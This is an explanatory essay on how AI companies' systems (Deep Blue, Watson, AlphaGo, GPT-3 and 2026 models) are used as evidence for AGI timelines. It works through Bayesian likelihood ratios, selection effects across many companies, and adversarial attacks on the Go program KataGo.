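# Using Companies' AI Systems as Evidence of the Pace of AI Progress

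## What does a company's AI system tell us about timelines?

Timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give them as probabilities by date. In conversation, people often give only the year by which they see a 50% chance of human-level AI. *A Sketch of Good Communication*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes people arguing over that year by telling each other that they have given too little weight to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind. When a large company shows a system that does something new, commentators, investors and officials commonly use it to judge how fast AI is advancing and how near advanced AI is.

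VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed results from ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The article concluded that the Singularity, the point after which machines drive progress faster than people can follow, had not come, because people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In December, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, extrapolated from the year's acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he thought that what people expect AI to do would change totally by the end of 2027.

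Timelines most often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and the choice of definition can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level in many domains. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and researchers checked it. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two targets sound nearly the same.

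Companies and commentators also make their own claims about AGI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of an "AGI era". As Bauschard pointed out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), that is a claim about history. OpenAI had not said that it had tested Astra for AGI and that the model had passed. A November 2026 newsletter post, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, set a limited target, an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. It found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, but acknowledged that this target leaves out most actual jobs.

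### Why companies' systems became the main evidence

Around 2012, when the current methods of machine learning took hold, universities still produced most of the best-performing models. Ten years later, industry teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models and academic teams produced 2, according to *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024). For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of 95 notable models to industry and one to academia. The report uses a list from the research organisation Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the list covers the models that people noticed, not every model produced.

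Computing power accounts for much of the shift. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Industry carried out almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Universities can rent machines from cloud companies, but firms also have large private datasets and can outbid universities for researchers. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) described both advantages. Running a trained model also takes computing power, called inference compute, and a developer can often get a better result from the same model by using more of it.

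A few firms hold the strongest AI systems, and outsiders see only part of what these firms have. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. Some models remain unreleased. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that governments may find it harder to track gains in ability as research moves into companies that publish less. Outsiders therefore have to infer the pace of progress from what the systems visibly do, and the companies largely decide what to show.

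### The kinds of observation

A staged demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, on a task that the company or an invited tester chose. The Fable 5.2 post describes one example, in which its writer, who had access before the launch, asked the model for the most impressive thing it could make for readers, and it produced a video from that one prompt. Such a result is good evidence of what the system can do at its best, but little evidence of how well it does everyday work.

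A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare different AI systems on the same questions. The best-known older example, MMLU, covers 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test or a job, so the same model can get different scores with different harnesses.

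Once a product is released, outsiders choose which tasks to try, and they find weaknesses that the company has no reason to display. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in December 2026. He thought it was more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical respects, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but a table of scores leaves out this sort of information.

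*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several internal usage figures from companies that use their own models to build the next ones. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, though the paper warns that this self-assessment is probably too high. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. That figure bears closely on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but the share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. Growth from such a low starting point could mean that AI has transformed the laboratory's work, or only that the laboratory recently adopted the tool.

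Revenue is the least direct measure of what a system can do. It shows what customers will pay for, which depends on price, sales effort and competition as well as ability. Investment is a related signal, since a firm that spends heavily on data centres presumably expects a return. Sarma and colleagues rate investment as a robust sign of what the industry believes. They also consider it circular, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they fear a rival will succeed first.

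### From a feat to a date

An argument from any observation to a date has five steps, which this section illustrates with the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge, and says that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

1. Observed performance: a computer accepted a proof. Reports of a performance can be wrong, or can leave out how much of the work people did.
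2. The ability behind it: the observer infers that the system is good at mathematical research, or at research in general. The task may have needed less general skill than it seemed to, or may have had a convenient feature, such as automatic checking, that most work lacks.
3. The rate at which that ability grows: one proof gives no rate, so the observer compares it with what earlier systems did. The comparison fails if the test, the harness or the amount of compute changed in between.
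4. The distance still to go: the observer sets the present ability against a definition of AGI. The part that remains may be far harder than the part already done.
5. A date: the observer divides the distance by the rate. The rate may not hold, because money or data can run short, or because AI systems begin to speed up the research.

Reasoning from an AI system to timelines can fail at the first step, as it did in early 2026, when more than a million AI agents appeared to be populating a social network called Moltbook. The network drew wide public attention until security researchers found that people were directing most of the activity. For the fourth step, Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that exceeds human performance in 80% of domains. It may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what makes up the last 20%.

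Errors in the later steps also multiply. Suppose an observer divides the estimated distance by the estimated rate and gets four years. If the true distance and the true rate could each be half or double the estimate, the wait could be anything from one year to sixteen. People who agree about the feat can therefore give very different dates, and *A Sketch of Good Communication* argues for this reason that the causal model behind a date is more interesting than the date.

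### How far one feat should move an estimate

Nobody needs to complete all five steps to learn something from a feat. A more modest use is to ask whether it favours one view of the pace of progress over another. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which in the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly a person favours one hypothesis over another before the observation, and the posterior odds are how strongly they favour it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

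Someone who gives a 30% probability to fast progress and 70% to slow progress has prior odds of 3 to 7. If a company then announces a feat that had a 60% chance of happening by now under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress, the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 6 to 7, and the probability of fast progress rises to 6/13, or 46%. If the feat instead had an 80% chance under fast progress and a 70% chance under slow progress, the ratio is 8/7, the odds become 24 to 49, and the probability rises only to 33%.

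The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the feat was under one timeline than the other, not on how impressive it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and a feat that would probably have happened under either timeline undermines neither. Surprise is also a poor guide to this difference in likelihood. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. But a forecast can be wrong because progress is fast or because the problem was easier than it looked.

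Mowshowitz argues for the second explanation in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*. He writes that many reasonable views of the road to AGI predict little about the next two years, and that someone who holds one of them should conclude from a win at Go or poker mainly that well-defined contests with simple positions and many possible moves are easier than people thought. A commenter on the post objected that "the problem was easier" could be used to excuse every achievement, and that a view that never moves towards AGI when machines succeed cannot be tested.

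The arithmetic partly supports both of them. In the 80%-against-70% case, the feat raises the estimate by only three points. If the date passes without the feat, the two likelihoods are 20% and 30%, and the probability of fast progress falls from 30% to 22%. A person may therefore react mildly to a success, provided that they would have reacted more strongly to a failure. The rule forbids lowering the estimate after a failure if a success would not have raised it. The commenter's worry about excuses remains, because people who choose the likelihoods after the event can produce almost any ratio. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tried to get such commitments in advance by asking a panel of AI researchers for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. The room fell silent, and two people gave tentative answers. Mowshowitz thought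 this was a fair response to a hard question, and his own candidate was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything.

The starting figure of 30% is also a judgement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a method for estimating when AGI might arrive. It starts from how easy the problem seemed before anyone tried it, then lowers the probability for each period of failure. The result depends heavily on that first guess. The foundation found that Laplace's rule, a traditional formula that amounts to assuming a 50% chance of success at the first attempt, gives estimates that are much too high.

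### Many companies, one headline

The example so far assumes that the observer was watching one company and waiting for one feat. In practice, people hear about whichever company succeeded, which changes the likelihoods.

Suppose ten companies each independently have a 0.2 probability of producing a striking feat this year if progress is fast, and 0.1 if it is slow. If a company the observer named beforehand produces a feat, the likelihood ratio in favor of fast progress is 2. But suppose the observer learns from the news only that at least one of the ten produced a feat. The probability of that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, if progress is fast, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4, which raises the 30% prior for fast progress to 37%. An observer who forgot the other nine companies would have raised it to 46%.

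Ten is a reasonable number, since Stanford HAI names about fifteen companies among the leading producers of notable models in 2025. With fifteen, the ratio drops to 1.2. The ratio also drops when a single company tries a model on many tasks and shows the public its best result. VentureBeat's list can be discounted for the same reason, because it collects successes from many groups and fields and omits failed attempts.

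The calculation treats the companies as independent, but they hire from each other, read the same papers and often buy the same chips, so their successes tend to coincide. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the ratio would return to 2. The real ratio is probably between 2 and the calculated figure.

An observer who knows how many companies succeeded can judge the pace of progress better than one who hears only that a striking feat occurred. With ten independent companies, we would expect an average of two feats a year if progress is fast and one if it is slow. If exactly three companies succeed, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 and the probability of fast progress rises from 30% to 60%. If exactly one succeeds, the ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls from 30% to 23%, even though a striking feat was in the news that year.

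## What did people conclude from Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo?

Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo each beat human champions in public, and from each win people drew conclusions about the future of AI. Enough years have passed to check those conclusions against what happened.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 3.5–2.5. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Like other chess programs of the time, Deep Blue looked ahead by working through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on. It could not follow most of these lines to the end of the game, so it stopped at some depth and scored each position with a formula called an evaluation function. It then played the move that led to the best score it could force.

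*Deep Blue*, by the machine's designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), describes a computer with 30 processors that handed positions to 480 chips built only for chess. The often-quoted speed of 200 million positions a second was typical for quiet positions, but the average in the longer searches of the 1997 match was 126 million. A three-minute search covered every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately, and followed the most forcing lines further.

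Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. Its evaluation function used more than 8,000 features of a position, such as trapped pieces or an exposed king. After the 1996 defeat, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. Some of the new features addressed specific problems in the Kasparov games, and others came from test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue could not play or learn any other game.

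Even so, the match caused alarm. *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover under the words "The Brain's Last Stand", and the columnist Charles Krauthammer told his readers to be afraid. He was struck by the second game, in which the machine had played the patient, strategic chess that people associated with human masters. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reports that many people drew a milder conclusion from the match, that computer scientists would eventually build programs that could win at any game.

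Others replied that chess didn't require intelligence after all. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. When Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue's victory would have been very strong evidence that general AI had arrived if his 1979 guess had been right, but the machine plainly had no general intelligence, so he gave up the guess.

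Many AI researchers see this sort of reply as a bad habit. People say a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then say it never did. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for the quip that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, wrote after the match that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

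Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable, because anyone could look at how Deep Blue worked and see that its methods would not carry over to other tasks. It is harmful to skip that inspection and decide that a task requires less ability than previously thought simply because a machine has done it. One safeguard is to list beforehand what else a system should be able to do if the task requires general ability, and then test the system on those things.

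IBM retired Deep Blue after the match. Its method did not carry over to Go, which has far more possible moves and for which nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did so 19 years later. Hut was right that Deep Blue's method would not soon work for Go, but he had no way of knowing how quickly someone might develop a different method.

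### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants ever on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The show's clues are often indirect and full of wordplay, so a simple keyword search does badly on them. Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a city or a novelist. It then searched a large stored collection of reference works and other texts for candidate answers. Many separate scoring programs checked each candidate against the evidence, for example by testing whether the dates fitted. A statistical model trained on old clues combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson pressed the buzzer only when that level was high enough.

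Watson received the clues as text because it could not see or hear, and it could not hold a conversation. On one clue in the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto", followed by question marks to show its low confidence.

IBM presented Watson's win as the start of something much broader. Ng's *AGI Progress Report* quotes a 2011 company video that promised a system for "all sorts of applications in the world", which would cut the time needed to answer very difficult problems. Medicine was the most prominent application. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it was using Watson to build an adviser for cancer doctors. Auditors at the University of Texas System reported in 2016 that the project had cost about $62 million and that the hospital was not using the product to treat patients.

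The audit is weaker evidence against Watson's abilities than it sounds, because the auditors examined contracts and spending and explicitly gave no opinion on whether the system worked. The hospital had also switched to a new medical records system, and nobody had connected the adviser to it. More direct evidence about quality comes from a 2018 report by the health news site STAT, which described internal IBM documents in which specialists complained of "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from a related product, Watson for Oncology. IBM's engineers and doctors at another hospital had trained that product partly on invented patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analysis business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies.

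People wrongly assumed that because Watson could answer quiz questions, it could answer difficult questions in general. A *Jeopardy!* clue has a short, agreed answer that usually appears in a reference work, and a contestant who isn't sure can stay silent. A cancer doctor has incomplete records and conflicting studies, and may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. IBM also had thousands of old clues with known answers to train on, but there was nothing comparable for choosing treatments.

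Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, put the IBM quotation beside DeepMind's statement on its AlphaGo page that the program's creative moments gave confidence that AI could multiply human ingenuity. He asked readers to guess who had made the two statements, because either could have come from a company selling language models. He thought some people had overestimated what Watson and AlphaGo could do, and that people were now overestimating language models in the same way.

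Ng's comparison is a good reason to give such statements little weight. If companies talk the same way about systems that lead to a great deal and systems that lead to very little, their talk doesn't help anyone tell the two apart. But the comparison doesn't show that the newer systems are as limited as Watson was. Ng also wrote that the field had made one year of progress on what might be a journey of 50 or 100 years, and he gave no calculation for that figure either.

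### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Before AlphaGo, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They judged a position by playing the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side won.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and guided it with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal values. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain that a "policy network" suggested likely moves, so that the search could ignore most of the others, and a "value network" estimated who would win from a given position, so that the search didn't have to go so deep. To choose a move, AlphaGo repeated these steps many times:

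1. Starting from the current position, it went down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result of that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus directs the search to promising moves that it has not yet examined much.
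2. When it reached a new position, it estimated the winner, using the value network together with a quick playout.
3. It updated the averages for every move on the way to that position.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million moves from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. The network then improved by playing against other versions of itself. During a game, AlphaGo examined roughly 60,000 positions a second, about one two-thousandth of Deep Blue's average, and played the move it had examined most often.

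In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game was so strange that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but it later proved decisive. According to Hassabis, more than 200 million people watched the match, and Move 37 showed that the program could do more than imitate human experts.

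AlphaGo could still only play Go. Its search used some hand-designed features, and its training began with human games.

### What people concluded from it

Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's methods were general-purpose, and hoped they might one day help with problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. Some of the press went much further. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, collected examples of what he considered "giddy overstatement", including a claim on the technology site Slashdot that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, objected to Hassabis's description of Go as a microcosm of the real world. Go players can both see the whole board and agree on exactly what counts as winning, which is rarely true in real life.

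Langford made two technical objections in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. First, researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search works unusually well in Go, so AlphaGo's success might not extend even to other board games. Second, DeepMind's earlier programs for Atari video games did poorly on about a quarter of the games. He suspected that these programs explored only by making small random changes to what they already did, and could not find strategies that required a long series of unfamiliar steps.

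The first objection held for less than two years. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone and, according to Hassabis, beat the best specialised chess programs. Success at board games is weak evidence against the second objection, because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength and gets a clear result at the end of every game.

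*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) generalised from AlphaGo's first two games, suggesting that games against a superhuman player would look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. Within days AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post.

The wins were strong evidence about AI's ability at Go. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that a program would beat a professional rose from 30% before the Fan Hui match to 90% after it, a 21-fold increase in the odds. No similar increase was justified for AGI, because a program was quite likely to win at Go around then whether AGI was 20 years away or 100.

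### Was AlphaGo ten years early?

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the original AlphaGo paper, claimed in its abstract that the system came a decade early. Hassabis repeated the claim in 2026.

Much of the evidence for this comes from one conversation. In 2014 a reporter for *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. He said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like to make predictions. After AlphaGo won, Oremus pointed out that *Wired* had warned that even this might be too optimistic. Coulom's guess was about eight years too late. But in 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, had also said about ten years, which was nearly right.

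In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage looked for a careful survey of what experts had expected but found none. He did find people who had expected the win much sooner than Coulom had. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told him in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. The closest thing to a proper forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. His prediction was one year too early.

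The trend had slowed after 2011, and Yamashita might have pushed his date back if he had repeated the exercise in 2014. It then sped up before DeepMind announced anything. Facebook's program darkfmcts3, the work of one or two people, gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months by using neural networks. An experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached an even higher rank in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that even this was unclear because the trend was based on results from small teams with small computers.

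DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, and the largest version it tested ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that run neural networks quickly. No Go program that Brundage knew of had used close to this much hardware. DeepMind's tests measured the effect of hardware in Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

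Brundage took two lessons from this. The first was that the jump in methods was smaller than the jump in results, though separating the two exactly would have required running the rival programs on equal machines. The second, which he thought important, was that the methods kept improving with more hardware. Before the Lee match, he extended the relationship between GPUs and ratings to the longer thinking time of a real game, and found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. He wrote that if AlphaGo won, people should become more confident that deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error) scales.

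The speed of progress in Go also depends on where the measurement starts, and most of the public saw only the last few years. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) estimated that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. They had passed beginner level by 1987 and reached superhuman play in 2017. The early part of the estimate is uncertain because the first programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings.

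### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that learned without any human games. AlphaGo Zero used one network, which took in the board position and produced both a set of move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the winner, v. It began with random moves and played against itself, running a tree search before each move. The search produced better move probabilities, π, than the network did alone, and each game ended with a winner, z. Training then adjusted the network's internal values, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

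l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, the second is large when its move probabilities differ from the search's, and the third discourages extreme internal values. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. They then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated all the versions against each other, with five seconds per move. The hardware column gives the number of GPUs or of tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks.

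| Version | Notable result | Hardware when playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Unlike the gains Brundage examined, the last two steps needed no extra hardware during play. AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs, while AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each used 4. Google DeepMind (2017) credited the falling power consumption first to better chips and more recently to better algorithms. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in an article accompanying the paper that systems based on reinforcement learning could do much better than those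 that rely on human expertise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the result was relevant to his old debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", Yudkowsky's term for a single AI system rapidly becoming more capable than the rest of the world put together. Yudkowsky expected that a better basic design could produce sudden, broad gains. Hanson expected AI ability to build up slowly from many specialised parts and much accumulated knowledge, supplied by many companies.

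Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that Hanson's view should have predicted something different. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet played better. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple design. Programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that progress on Go should have looked different if progress towards general AI were bound to be slow and dependent on a large market. He admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against it. That same month, he also argued that no "fire alarm" would warn people of AGI.

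Hanson replied that the question was about abilities across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and that success at one well-defined game was little evidence of those. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a welcome addition to the many simple tools that already beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. But people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he saw no reason to think that this was the last tool needed, or close to it. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

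The two men disagreed about how likely AlphaGo Zero was if Hanson's view was correct. If that view allows for a new simple tool every few years, the result was to be expected and hardly counts against it, but the result is stronger evidence against the view if it implies that accumulated knowledge is hard to replace. A commenter on Hanson's reply proposed a fairer test, which was to see whether AI systems kept becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complicated.

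DeepMind's tests support some of Yudkowsky's points. It tested the design separately from the training data and found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

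The claim about a single laboratory pulling ahead did not hold for long. By 2019 other groups had published open programs that worked similarly to AlphaGo. Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after training with a small fraction of the computing power.

On the larger question, later language models support Yudkowsky's view in one respect, since a single, fairly simple kind of network could handle a wide range of tasks. However, those models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human data. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much training data as needed, which is possible in few other activities. Yudkowsky later wrote that so little complexity had been needed that AI might spend some time at useful levels short of superintelligence, which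 he had previously thought less plausible.

### The attacks on KataGo

Everyone making these arguments assumed that the programs had mastered Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's internal values.

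When KataGo played without search, the first attack made it pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. The attacker won over 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

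The attacker itself played badly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and once won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people beat several other leading Go programs in the same way. AlphaGo was never available for such tests, but Wang and colleagues note that another group attacked a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games against it at a moderate search setting.

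KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the improved program. One won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, although it did worse when KataGo searched more. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. New ring attacks also beat a version of KataGo that the researchers had trained through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program they had built on a different type of network.

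A beginner can learn to defend against the ring after a short explanation, so the programs had evidently not learned a piece of Go that people find easy. Nobody had noticed this in several years of heavy use by professionals. "Superhuman" accurately described the programs' results against opponents who were trying to play good Go, but not what the programs had learned. An Elo rating cannot show this kind of gap, because it gives each player one number, based on the assumption that someone who beats a stronger player will usually beat a weaker one too.

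### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that people made the same mistake each time a program succeeded at something new. He called it the first-step fallacy, and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The reasoning that he objected to runs as follows:

1. A program has done part of what an intelligent person can do.
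2. Present programs and human-level intelligence lie on a single continuum, so any improvement in programs is movement along it.
3. Therefore the program has brought human-level intelligence closer.

Dreyfus accepted the first premise and rejected the second. His brother Stuart compared the argument to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. More climbing would take the monkey higher, but never to the moon. Dreyfus believed that AI faced a similar obstacle. In a game or a small artificial world, the programmer has already decided which facts matter, but a person in an ordinary situation has to work out what is relevant from an unlimited number of facts. Dreyfus thought this was a different problem, which a larger version of the same program would not solve.

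Deep Blue fits his description closely because its designers decided in advance which 8,000 features of a chess position mattered. Watson fits it fairly well.

The best reply to Dreyfus is that a success can be evidence of progress even if there is no single continuum, as long as its methods turn out to be useful for other things. Researchers can check this by seeing how much they have to rebuild for the next task. Deep Blue's chips were useless outside chess. AlphaGo's successor learned three games with one algorithm, and Hassabis describes AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Dreyfus's argument also can't be used to predict where the obstacle lies. In 1965 he made fun of how badly computers played chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him.

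Brundage had already identified a limit to this reply in 2016. He wrote that the field was finding general methods for building narrow systems, and that this need not bring it much closer to building general ones. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. DeepMind's researchers applied what they had learned from Go to biology, but they had to design and train a new system to do it, and Hassabis calls the company's scientific models "highly specialized".

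## What did people conclude from GPT-3 and GPT-4?

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, could switch from translating French to adding numbers when a user typed a different prompt. It would attempt almost any task that someone could put into words. People no longer had to judge AI by its strength at one game, and could argue about how general and reliable a system was.

### How GPT-3 learned from examples

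A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on text from the internet. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2. Both were transformers, a type of neural network, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few examples in the prompt. For translation, they typed some English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. This "few-shot" learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so whatever the model picks up from the examples is lost when someone starts a new prompt.

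GPT-3 did well on some tests and poorly on others. It got 80% of three-digit additions right, and the researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 addition problems in its training text, so it had not simply memorised the answers. People who read short news articles could tell GPT-3's from human ones only 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. But GPT-3 could not spell words backwards, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system.

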